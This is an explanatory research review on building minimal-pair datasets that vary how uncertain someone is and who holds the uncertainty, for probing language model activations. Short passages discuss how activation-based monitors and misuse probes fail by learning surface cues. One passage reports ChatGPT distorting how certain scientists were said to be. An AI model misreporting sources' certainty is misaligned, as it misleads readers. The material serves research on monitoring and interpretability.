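# Factorial minimal-pair datasets that cross the degree of uncertainty with who holds it

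## What does it mean to vary uncertainty and its holder independently?

A factorial minimal-pair dataset is a set of test sentences in which two or more properties vary independently. Linguists and AI researchers write such sentences to find out what a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes when it processes text. In a dataset about uncertainty, the two properties are how unsure someone is about a claim and who that someone is (the speaker, a named third person, the person addressed, or the language model itself). Varying them separately lets a researcher test whether the model's internal state represents uncertainty regardless of who holds it, the uncertainty of one particular party, or only the words that refer to a person. No published dataset appears to combine different degrees of uncertainty with all four parties, so the subject consists partly of a proposed design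 and partly of experiments that test pieces of it.

### One bridge, four sentences

The claim that a bridge was built before 1900 is a *proposition*, something a person can be more or less sure of. The *holder* is the person or system whose uncertainty a sentence reports or expresses. If Maria thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is that old, her *credence* is 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her *degree of uncertainty* is how far she is from being sure either way. It is highest at a credence of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so someone at 0.02 is as sure as someone at 0.98. Those two people differ in *leaning*, because the first is inclined to deny the proposition and the second to accept it. Everyday English often uses one word to express both degree and leaning. For example, "Maria doubts that the bridge was built before 1900" means that she is unsure and leans towards no.

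Ordinary phrases correspond to rough credences. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought the rain was. Individual answers varied, but the phrases fell into a consistent order across the group. The researchers wanted Sonia's credence, not the participant's, so for this experiment they chose statements that nobody could check, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. The bridge has no name for the same reason, since a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge would bring in whatever the model has learned about it.

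Now let the degree and the holder each take two values. Every sentence in the grid opens with "As to whether the bridge was built before 1900, ..." and ends in one of four ways:

| Holder | Certain | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | "... I am certain." | "... I am unsure." |
| Maria | "... Maria is certain." | "... Maria is unsure." |

Degree and holder are the *factors* of this design, the values they take are *levels*, and each combination of levels is a *cell*. A *factorial design* includes every cell. Belem and colleagues used the same principle to combine 60 uncheckable statements with 14 expressions of uncertainty, for 840 combinations. The number of sentences grows quickly, since four holders at five degrees of uncertainty already need 20 sentences for a single proposition.

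Two neighbouring cells form a *minimal pair*, which *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) defines as two sentences that differ only in one targeted property. Such pairs are useful when a researcher subtracts a model's internal numbers for one sentence from those for the other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this with "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The subtraction cancels the shared topic and wording and leaves the difference between true and false. Subtracting "I am certain" from "I am unsure" should likewise remove the bridge, the date and the speaker.

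English says "certain that" but "unsure whether", so the most natural sentences about the bridge would differ in two words. Putting the question first avoids this. It also leaves open which answer the speaker favors, since a certain speaker may be certain of yes or of no. "Not certain" would be a worse choice than "unsure", because the added "not" shifts the position of every later word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* raises this problem for its own sentences. Changing "I am" to "Maria is" still changes two words, because the English verb agrees with its subject, so the pair is minimal in the property under test but not quite in its wording.

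### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a standard design. The list after layer ℓ is the list after layer ℓ−1 plus two additions, one from the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on the token by itself:

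h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

An *activation* here is this list for one token after one layer. The choice of token matters because, in most current chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. The activations at the word "bridge" are therefore identical in all four sentences, since the holder and the degree come later. The final full stop is a better place to look because it comes after both.

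A *linear probe* is about the simplest tool for reading an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "uncertain" if the total passes a threshold. Training finds weights that give the right answer on labelled examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual inference that if the probe performs well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. The review also lists reasons for caution, including that a successful probe reveals a correlation but doesn't show that the model uses the information. For uncertainty, the choice of training sentences can cause problems even before the probe is trained.

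### A probe that only needs the word "I"

Suppose a researcher gathers uncertain sentences from a web forum, where people write about themselves, and sentences that express certainty from news reports, where people write about others. The training data then cover only two cells of the grid, "I am unsure" and "Maria is certain". The word "I" appears in every uncertain sentence and in none of the others, so a probe that detects "I" and ignores uncertainty will score 100%.

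Testing on new sentences, the usual safeguard, does not help. If they come from the same two sources, they contain the same coincidence and the probe scores 100% again, even if they are about other bridges, pets or rainfall. Collecting ten times as much data from those sources does not help either.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) measured this effect directly, using a representation that did not contain the concept being probed for. When the concept's label was uncorrelated with another feature that the representation did contain, the probe scored about 50%, as it should have. As the correlation rose, so did the probe's accuracy, even though the concept was still absent. The same can happen in realistic monitoring tasks. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts did poorly once the researchers controlled for surface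 patterns, because the probes had mostly learned phrasing and trigger words.

### Three explanations for a perfect score

A probe with a perfect score on "I am unsure" and "Maria is certain" may have found any of these:

- uncertainty, whoever holds it;
- the uncertainty of one holder, here the speaker;
- the surface marks of a person, here the word "I".

All three produce the same outputs on the training sentences but differ on the two cells missing from the training data. In the table, "fires" means that the probe's output indicates uncertainty.

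| What the probe has found | "I am unsure" (trained) | "Maria is certain" (trained) | "I am certain" (new) | "Maria is unsure" (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, whoever holds it | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| The speaker's uncertainty | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| The word "I" | fires | silent | fires | silent |

Both "I am certain" and "Maria is unsure" are needed to test what a probe detects. A probe that detects the word "I" will fire on "I am certain", even though that sentence expresses no uncertainty. If a probe doesn't fire on it, "Maria is unsure" then shows whether the probe responds to anyone's uncertainty or only to the speaker's.

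Accuracy is best reported separately for each of the four cells, because a single figure can hide where a probe fails. A probe for the speaker's uncertainty, scored for uncertainty in general, is right in three of the four cells. Its 75% accuracy looks like that of a decent but noisy probe, although all its errors are in the cell where Maria is uncertain. The "I" detector gets 50% over the whole grid and 0% on the two new cells.

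In a fourth possible pattern, the probe fires on both new sentences. Most likely, it has learned to recognise Maria's certainty and fires whenever that is missing, so it too tracks only one holder. Real probes also return graded scores. A weighted sum can draw partly on "I" and partly on uncertainty, so that it separates the training sentences perfectly but gives the new ones middling scores. Measuring *cross-holder transfer*, or how well a probe trained on one holder works on another, therefore takes more than counting right and wrong answers.

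The four sentences in the grid express uncertainty only with the word "unsure", so a probe that detects that word gives the same results on them as one that detects uncertainty. Telling the two probes apart requires other phrases, such as "Maria has no idea" or "I couldn't say", so a usable dataset needs several phrases for each degree of uncertainty. It also needs more than two holders, because a probe that works for the speaker and for Maria may not work for the person addressed.

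The closest precedent for this worry concerns opinions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied methods that search activations for a model's knowledge without using labels. They gave the models film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. When they randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the resulting classifiers predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. When they instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%), and many of the classifiers sorted the prompts perfectly by the meaningless word. Plots showed that the activations still contained information about the reviews, but the methods had picked up whichever feature stood out most.

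So one experiment produced a classifier that seemed to track another holder's state of mind, and the other produced a classifier for a surface mark. Even the Alice result is ambiguous. Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that their classifier may have detected only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, without representing Alice's view, and their design had no cell that could distinguish the two explanations.

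The parallel is limited because these methods worked without labels, and an ordinary probe trained on correct labels did well throughout. But correct labels help only if they favour one explanation over the others. If "I" and uncertainty always occur together in the training set, correct labels fit both features equally well.

### Why it matters who is unsure

So far the uncertainty has been *stated uncertainty*, which someone has put into words. Much of the practical interest is in the model's own *internal uncertainty*. Researchers measure this from the model's output probabilities, from how much its answers vary when they repeat a question, or from how often it is right. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes the common method, which is to train a simple classifier, generally a single linear layer, to predict from the model's activations whether its answer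 will be correct. Such classifiers, called probes, are attractive for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, for probes that detect misuse, that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The paper also warns that probes are fragile when the inputs change.

Suppose a monitor passes a model's answer to a human expert whenever the model seems unsure. A user asks for a summary of a survey report in which an engineer says she is unsure of a bridge's age, and the model correctly writes that the engineer is unsure. The model has no reason to be unsure of that summary, so the monitor should not pass it to the expert. A probe for anyone's uncertainty would fire anyway. A probe for first-person uncertainty could also fire if the user had begun with "I'm not sure I understand this report". A probe that detects uncertainty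 regardless of who holds it would be the best result for a theorist, but this monitor needs one that detects only the model's uncertainty.

Current readouts of uncertainty leave the question open. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) turns published lists of words for uncertainty and certainty into directions in the model's activations. Its score combines the reading along these directions with the spread of the model's output probabilities. Among answers of similar length, the score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones about 68% to 71% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Counting the uncertainty words in the model's reasoning gives 52% to 59%. On one model, Gemma 4, the score did just as well on reasoning that contained none of the words, so keyword spotting does not explain its performance. But the benchmarks are questions with known answers and do not vary whose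 uncertainty a text reports.

One of their illustrations shows why that might matter. Asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, the model Qwen3.5 answered, without hedging, that Shakespeare never specifies it. The readout classed that part of the answer as "incompleteness", meaning missing information. This was not a false alarm, because the readout classifies the kind of uncertainty and not the amount. But it suggests that a gap in the subject matter and a gap in the model's knowledge can get the same label. Probes trained on correctness have a different weakness. In the same study, the average scores of linear and multi-layer probes fell from 75% to 82% on the benchmark they were trained on to 60% to 69% on others. The probes had evidently learned something specific to each benchmark, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

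Errors of this kind can also pass from one part of a system to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) tests systems in which an AI agent searches the web and passes its answer to another component, along with an uncertainty signal taken from the agent's activations. Web pages often contain other people's hedges. If the signal reflected a historian's "probably", the next component would treat a sound answer as unreliable.

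Confidence can also be attributed to the wrong holder. Belem and colleagues show that models' interpretations of a speaker's uncertainty shift with what the models themselves hold true. A monitor could make the reverse mistake and treat the user's confidence as the model's. Suppose a user writes "I am certain that the bridge was built before 1900" and asks for the text of a plaque. The model has no information about the bridge but uses the user's date. A monitor that responds to the user's certainty raises no flag, so nobody checks the text.

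## Which existing datasets vary the degree, the holder or both?

Some existing datasets cover many degrees of uncertainty with one kind of holder, and others compare holders at a single degree. One corpus varies both, but it consists of news reports, so nobody controlled the wording.

Most of these datasets test a model's answers, not its activations, and a wrong answer can have two causes. Suppose Maria thinks a false claim is probably true, and a model asked to estimate her credence gives a low figure. The model may have confused the holders and given its own credence, or it may have confused the task and judged whether the claim is true. The difference matters for probe design because a model that confuses the holders may have no separate representation of Maria's uncertainty to find, while one that confuses the task may have that representation but fail to use it.

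### News reports with a label for every source

FactBank is the corpus that varies both the degree of uncertainty and who holds it. *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) describes 208 news reports in which annotators marked about 9,500 events, meaning anything that a word such as "resigned" or "vulnerable" refers to. For each event, they recorded how certain each relevant source presents it to be. The source is the holder, and can be the author, someone the author cites, an unnamed party behind a phrase like "it was expected that", or the missing speaker of an unattributed quotation. Two annotators agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

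Each label combines certainty with polarity, which is whether the source presents the event as happening or not happening. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, treat these as two separate axes, and they correspond roughly to degree and leaning. They also stress that a label describes what the source wants readers to believe, which may differ from the source's real state of mind. In other words, FactBank covers stated uncertainty only. de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*, give the counts:

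| Label | How the source presents the event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | Certainly the case | 7,749 | 57.6% |
| PR+ | Probably the case | 363 | 2.7% |
| PS+ | Possibly the case | 226 | 1.7% |
| CT− | Certainly not the case | 433 | 3.2% |
| PR− | Probably not the case | 56 | 0.4% |
| PS− | Possibly not the case | 14 | 0.1% |
| CTu | The source knows whether it is the case, but the text doesn't tell which | 12 | 0.1% |
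| Uu | The source doesn't know, or doesn't commit | 4,607 | 34.2% |

Two holders often get different labels for the same event. In one sentence, some experts predict that the arrival of the company Anheuser means trouble for an industry's earnings. The experts get PR+ for that event and the author gets Uu. In another, analysts have said that the computer maker Sun is vulnerable to competition. The analysts get CT+ and the author again gets Uu.

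A factorial design needs these contrasts, but FactBank supplies them in very uneven numbers. The four "probable" and "possible" labels together account for 659 of 13,460 annotations, or less than 5%. Splitting those 659 by kind of source would leave some cells almost empty.

The labels also depend systematically on the holder. Annotators had to go by the words alone and ignore how reliable a source was, so a verb such as "said" marks the author as uncommitted however sure the cited person is. A probe trained on these labels could do quite well by learning to recognise reporting verbs, which is the same problem as with the web forum and the news reports. Uu also covers both authors who are unsure and authors who don't give their opinion, and a study of uncertainty has to separate the two. Whoever wrote the sentence about Sun may have a firm opinion of the company and not give it, so the label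 is not evidence of a credence near 0.5.

The reports also contain no minimal pairs, except those that researchers have made. Saurí and Pustejovsky took a newspaper sentence about EU states that will "continue to refuse to allow" passengers to carry duty-free drinks. They changed the phrase to "continue to allow" and then to "may refuse to allow", leaving almost every other word the same. Carrying the drinks is something that won't happen in the original, a fact in the second version and an open possibility in the third. The holder is the author in all three versions.

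Most later work kept only the author as holder. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, use only FactBank's labels for the author, as other groups had done before them, and predicting the labels of nested sources has remained a smaller line of research. They also present a larger corpus of 27,289 events that includes blogs, emails and reviews, where the labels are spread far more evenly than in news. Annotators answered whether an event had happened according to the author, then rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 4. The rating therefore reflects a reader's confidence about the text rather than a source's certainty about the event, which is what FactBank labels. Rudinger and colleagues convert both to one scale from −3 to 3, so anyone who pools the corpora mixes the two holders, with nothing in the data to mark the difference.

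De Marneffe and colleagues made the same change of holder deliberately. They gave 642 FactBank sentences to ten readers each and encouraged them to use their knowledge of the world. At least six of the ten agreed on 78% of the sentences. If the *New York Times* reports that a company said its chairman had resigned, they argue, readers will conclude that he resigned, even though the word "said" doesn't guarantee it. They also tried a shorter list of labels, reasoning that "probably not" logically amounts to "possibly". Readers agreed with one another less when they used it, which is a reason to record which way a reader leans separately from the degree of uncertainty.

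### Fourteen expressions, always in the third person

Belem and colleagues used the same frame for every sentence, "[name] believes it is [expression] that [statement]", with a name picked at random. Each participant rated 28 sentences, two for each expression, and the study compared ten language models' answers with theirs. Each model answer was scored by the percentage of human answers that gave the same number. Someone who always gave the most popular number would score 27.6, and the average individual scored 17.6.

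On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models beat the average individual. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, while two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1 and 8.1. Most of the models could turn "Sonia believes it is unlikely" into a sensible probability as long as they had no other information about whether the statement was true.

Belem and colleagues then used 60 checkable statements, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. These came from easy trivia questions, with the right answer used for true statements and a wrong one for false statements. The expressions had not changed, so the ratings should not have either, but agreement with the human standard fell by an average of 4.3 points across the ten models, compared with 0.9 points for people. Among the six best-scoring models, the mean rating was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. In a further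 test with 400 school science statements, the gap was between 5.9 and 17.3 points for every model except Gemma.

The researchers conclude that models tend to confuse their own belief with someone else's, which would be a confusion of holders. The differences between expressions fit that explanation better than they fit a misunderstanding of the task. The gap between true and false statements was 49.5 points for "possible" but close to 5.7 for most models for "uncertain", whereas a model that ignored Sonia and reported whether the statement was true should show a large gap for both. Models seem to use their own credence to fill in whatever an expression leaves open, which is a lot in the case of "possible".

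Still, some of this may be reasonable guesswork. Most people know the capital of Peru, so Sonia probably does too, and a reader who has to put a number on her "possible" could fairly take that into account. People did this far less than the models did, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the models' gap is a mistake. Testing that would require sentences in which the model's credence differs from what Sonia is likely to believe, for instance because she has just read a guidebook with an error in it.

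Two headlines in the same paper are harder to excuse. The researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed something was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" human-caused climate change, but that a study "suggests possible link" between early vaccination and autism. Caution about vaccine misinformation is sensible in a chatbot, but here it changed how certain the scientists were reported to be.

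The main limitation for separating degree from holder is that everyone on the list, including Sonia and Maria, is a third person, so the holder's name changes but the kind of holder doesn't.

### One verb, two kinds of holder

KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, has the opposite strength. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 statements from ten fields, half true and half false. Each true statement has a false partner. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" is paired with a version that names the UK. The researchers used thirteen templates to turn the statements into 13,000 questions and tested fifteen models of the time on them.

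Two of the templates come close to being a minimal pair for the holder. One is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p stands for the statement, and the other replaces "I" with James or Mary. The right answer is always yes, whether or not p is true. The average accuracies were:

| Holder | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker ("I") | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| James or Mary | about 95% | 80.7% |

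Changing the holder lowered scores by about three points when the statement was true and by 26 when it was false. So the models had trouble with the speaker's false beliefs, not with the word "I" in general. GPT-4 confirmed only 22% of the speaker's false beliefs but 74% of James's.

Two observations suggest that these errors come from confusion about the task rather than confusion between the speaker and the model. First, one variant of the test adds a second holder with the opposite view, stating that James believes p and Mary does not, and then asks about James. A model that mixes up holders should do worse on this variant, but accuracy on false statements rose by 11.7 points, excluding one small model, Mistral 7B, which did much worse on one version. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the repeated "believe" makes the type of question clearer. Second, many of the wrong answers rejected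 the stated belief on the grounds that the facts were wrong.

They don't settle the matter for the speaker, because both holders in that variant are third persons. The speaker is also the model's user, and a chatbot should normally correct a user who has a fact wrong, whereas James isn't there to be corrected. The gap may therefore depend more on who is taking part in the conversation than on whose belief the sentence reports.

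KaBLE provides little information about degree. Its first-person and third-person questions share only the verb "believe", which is vague about how sure the believer is. The questions in the "know" templates are different, so they don't provide a matching second degree.

### Eighteen expressions, always with "I"

Nguyen and Salim's August 2026 follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, keeps KaBLE's statements and first-person question but replaces "believe" with each of 18 expressions, from "am certain" and "was told" to "seriously doubt". They tested ten open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

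Averaged over the ten models, accuracy with "believe" was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones. This gap ranged from +50 points for "vaguely remember" to −14 for "seriously doubt", where models did better on false claims. "Am certain" had the second-largest gap, at +49. Since a vague memory and complete certainty produced almost the same gap, the degree of uncertainty can't explain it.

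Percentages gave a cleaner comparison. At stated confidence levels from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 80% confident", the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and barely changed on true ones.

The questions behind these results never test degree. Each question repeats the expression from the statement before it, as in "I vaguely remember that X. Do I vaguely remember that X?", and the answer is always yes. A model that couldn't tell a vague memory from certainty could still get every question right. Belem and colleagues asked for a number, so their test does depend on degree. Nguyen and Salim's sentences are still useful for reading activations, because they keep the speaker and claim the same across 18 forms.

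What the study does well is look for the cause of the errors. Another model sorted a sample of the written reasoning by its main strategy, and 42.9% of it consisted chiefly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, that reasoning led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Some feature of the prompts might have caused both the checking and the errors, so the researchers changed the instructions as well. The table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models:

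| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one instruction, to leave aside whether the claim is true, recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the models could already largely do the task. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, and the recovery is the best evidence for it in any of these datasets. But the instruction also tells the model to leave its own opinion aside, so it would help just as much if the model were mixing its own credence with the user's.

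The researchers found a little more support by reducing the models' attention from the answer to the words of the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether the claims were true, its accuracy on false ones fell from 83% to 80%. So in that model, fact-checking can be made to interfere less with belief questions without much loss of accuracy in fact-checking itself. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit.

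To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would need to give the same instruction with different holders. If telling models not to fact-check raised the speaker's score to James's level and barely changed James's score, confusion about the task would explain KaBLE's gap. If a large gap remained, the holder would matter in its own right. Nguyen and Salim can't make that comparison because their holder is always "I". Their 80.7% matches KaBLE's figure for James and Mary only by coincidence, since the models and expressions are different.

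They did not test closed frontier models either, and warn that these may behave differently. The models in the other two studies date from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of 2026 may therefore no longer fail in these ways.

### Minimal pairs without a holder, and holders without minimal pairs

The dataset in *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, 2025) is the hardest to use for probing, although it looks the most like a ready-made set of minimal pairs. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh compiled 3,114 pairs of certain and uncertain sentences and read the activations of three small models. Despite the title, they made the pairs from claims in a general dataset on persuasion, for example that governments and technology companies must do more to protect privacy. The prompt hides the word "must" and offers two replacements, A) Must and B) Might. The two members of a pair are identical except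 for the final letter, which is A in one and B in the other.

The researchers measure how far apart the two activations are at the last token, averaged over all N pairs:

MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖h(ℓ, certain) − h(ℓ, uncertain)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, this length rises from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at the last, which Sridhar and colleagues take as evidence that deeper layers increasingly encode uncertainty.

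But the last token is the letter, so part of the distance must come from the difference between A and B. Swapping the options in half the pairs would not remove this part, since distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. A fairer baseline would be the same prompt with two equally certain options, such as "large" and "big". If the distance grew just as much from layer to layer, the growth would have nothing to do with uncertainty. "Must" is also a poor choice for this claim because it expresses a duty here, and changing it to "might" replaces that duty with a possibility, which is more than a change in degree. Since no sentence names a holder, the pairs can't show whether a model confuses holders.

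Real conversations have many holders but no matched sentences. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, had eight models read negotiations, chats between strangers and booking conversations, and estimate how certain a participant was of something, such as liking the other person. For the negotiations and chats, the correct answers come from participants' own ratings after the conversation. This is an advantage over every other dataset here, which takes the degree from the wording.

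The models explained at most 7% of the variation between people. In one negotiation, Llama 3.1 70B put a participant's certainty of being satisfied at 40%, when the participant's own rating implied 11%. Participants rated how satisfied they were or how much they liked someone, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities of being more satisfied, or liking the partner more, than chance would predict. An error could come from the model or from that conversion. A stranger's feelings may also be hard to guess from a transcript, and Sicilia and Alikhani note that people find the task difficult too. So the low score is weak evidence for either kind of confusion. The researchers leave controlled sentences, which would rule out misleading cues, to future work.

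The matched notes in Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) vary neither the degree of uncertainty nor its holder, but they show how a small dataset can mislead. Each note makes the same claim with the same qualification in two forms, once in brackets and once in labelled fields for source and certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then shortened the notes. With sixty claims, the qualification survived about 15 percentage points more often in the labelled form on both models. An earlier set of ten claims, all about office work, had shown a difference of only 3.7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kwon had drawn two conclusions from the smaller set and withdrew both. A factorial dataset with twenty cells but only ten propositions, all on one topic, could mislead its makers in the same way.

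### Which cells are still missing

The third-person sentences from Belem and colleagues and the first-person sentences from Nguyen and Salim differ in their uncertainty expressions, their statements and the question at the end, as well as in who holds the uncertainty. If the two sets were combined into a full grid, a probe that told a third person's uncertainty from the speaker's might only have learned which dataset a sentence came from.

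Extending one frame would be safer. "Sonia believes it is unlikely that ..." needs little change to become "I believe it is unlikely that ..." or "You believe it is unlikely that ...". The proposed set would cross the 60 uncheckable statements with 14 expressions and three holders, giving 2,520 sentences, though the "you" version would sound odd in many contexts. The model itself is harder to add as a holder, because studies of its internal uncertainty measure something that no sentence frame controls.

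| Dataset | Degrees | Holders | Wording controlled? | Missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank, Saurí and Pustejovsky | Certain, probable, possible and uncommitted, with leaning | Author, cited sources | No | Addressee and model; very few "probable" or "possible" cases |
| Reader labels for FactBank, de Marneffe and colleagues | Seven of FactBank's eight labels | Reader | No | Every other holder |
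| Larger event corpus, Rudinger and colleagues | Scale from −3 to 3 | Reader, judging the author's meaning | No | Every other holder |
| Uncertainty expressions, Belem and colleagues | 14 expressions | Named third person | Yes | Speaker, addressee and model at every degree |
| KaBLE, Suzgun and colleagues | One shared verb, "believe" | Speaker, named third person | Yes | Addressee and model; all other degrees |
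| KaBLE with new expressions, Nguyen and Salim | 18 expressions | Speaker | Yes | Third person, addressee and model at every degree |
| "Clinical" certainty pairs, Sridhar and colleagues | Two | None named | Partly; the final letter changes with the degree | Every named holder |
| Conversation forecasts, Sicilia and Alikhani | Continuous, converted from ratings | Participants in a conversation | No | Model; matched sentences for any holder |
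| Matched notes, Kwon | Several, not varied systematically | Several, not varied systematically | Yes, for the form of the note | No crossing of degree and holder |

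## How can the degree of uncertainty be made the same for every holder?

Changing "Sonia believes it is unlikely" to "I believe it is unlikely" fills a missing cell only if "unlikely" conveys the same credence in both sentences. If readers take "unlikely" to mean 20% for Sonia and 30% for the speaker, the sentences differ in both degree and holder, and a probe could tell the holders apart by the degree alone. A designer therefore has to define the levels in numbers, then check with readers that each sentence conveys its intended level.

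### Five levels on two sides of the question

The usual measure of how unsure a credence c leaves someone is binary entropy:

H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1−c) log₂(1−c)

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) defines entropy in general as how unexpected the outcome will be on average. With only two outcomes, true and false, this reduces to the formula above. A credence of 0.5 gives 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.47 bits, because swapping c and 1−c only swaps the formula's two terms.

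"I doubt that the bridge was built before 1900" is a poor example of high uncertainty. If it reports a credence of 0.1, the speaker is less than half as uncertain as someone who has no idea either way. A dataset that labels the "doubt" sentences uncertain and the "90% sure" sentences certain would train a probe to detect disbelief.

"Uncertain" has a milder form of the same problem. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) asked 256 French speakers to rate football predictions from 0 (the speaker is certain that the team will not win) to 10 (certain that it will). "Very uncertain that" averaged 3.2 and "not certain that" 4.3, so both leaned towards the team not winning. A later experiment with Birmingham students can't be counted as a replication, because the paper prints identical means and standard deviations for "very uncertain" and "almost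 certain", which looks like a copying error. The word "that" may be partly responsible for the lean, since it introduces one answer, which makes "uncertain" sound like reluctance to accept it. "Uncertain whether" doesn't single out an answer, but the experiment did not test it.

A scale of five levels can cover both sides. The credences below are a proposal, and the wording completes "As to whether the bridge was built before or after 1900, Maria is ...":

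| Level | Wording | Credence in "before" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure not | "... sure it was after." | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Leaning against | "... inclined to say after." | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Undecided | "... undecided." | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Leaning towards | "... inclined to say before." | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Sure | "... sure it was before." | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The two "sure" sentences differ in leaning but not in entropy, and the same is true of the two "inclined" sentences. Isolating the degree is harder, because changing it on one side of 0.5 also changes the credence. Going from "sure it was before" to "inclined to say before" raises the entropy but lowers the credence, so a probe that reads only credence would respond too. Going from "sure it was after" to "inclined to say after" raises both. A probe for degree therefore gives a higher output in both comparisons, while a probe for credence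 gives a lower output in the first and a higher output in the second.

Over all five levels, the correlation between credence and entropy is zero because the scale is symmetrical. Over the top three levels, from "sure" to "undecided", it is −0.94. A dataset limited to those three can barely distinguish growing uncertainty from shrinking belief, however many sentences it has.

The entropy curve is also fairly flat in the middle, so the "inclined" levels are much closer to "undecided" than to "sure". This isn't a problem if a probe only has to rank the sentences. For a probe that predicts a number of bits, credences near 0.13 and 0.87 would fall about halfway between "undecided" and "sure", but few people would call a credence of 0.87 an inclination.

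### Words, percentages and evidence

Psychologists have measured the meanings of probability words for decades. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) used *membership functions* for words such as "doubtful", "probable" and "likely". A membership function scores how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 1. The score is 0 where the word does not apply at all, 1 where it definitely applies, and in between for borderline cases. "Probable" might score 1 at a probability of 0.75, 0.5 at a probability of 0.6, and 0 at a probability of 0.3. The scores need not add up to 1, since a vague word can fit a range of probabilities perfectly well.

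Two phrases can therefore share a best single number but differ in the range of numbers they fit. "Undecided" and "exactly 50% sure" both centre on 0.5, but "undecided" would also fit someone at 0.45. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared direct estimates of fit with judgments about pairs to examine whether the measured vagueness depends on the method. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) scaled 18 expressions in three ways, asking for the best single number, for the acceptable range of numbers, and for the expressions that suit a given number. The three methods agreed closely, which suggests that one number per sentence is enough for a rating study.

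The 1989 study also found that "likely" is closer to 50% than "unlikely" is. If "likely" meant 0.7 and "unlikely" 0.2, their entropies would be 0.88 and 0.72 bits, so a contrast meant to change only the leaning would also change the degree of uncertainty. The wording in the table avoids this by changing "before" to "after" and keeping the uncertainty words the same.

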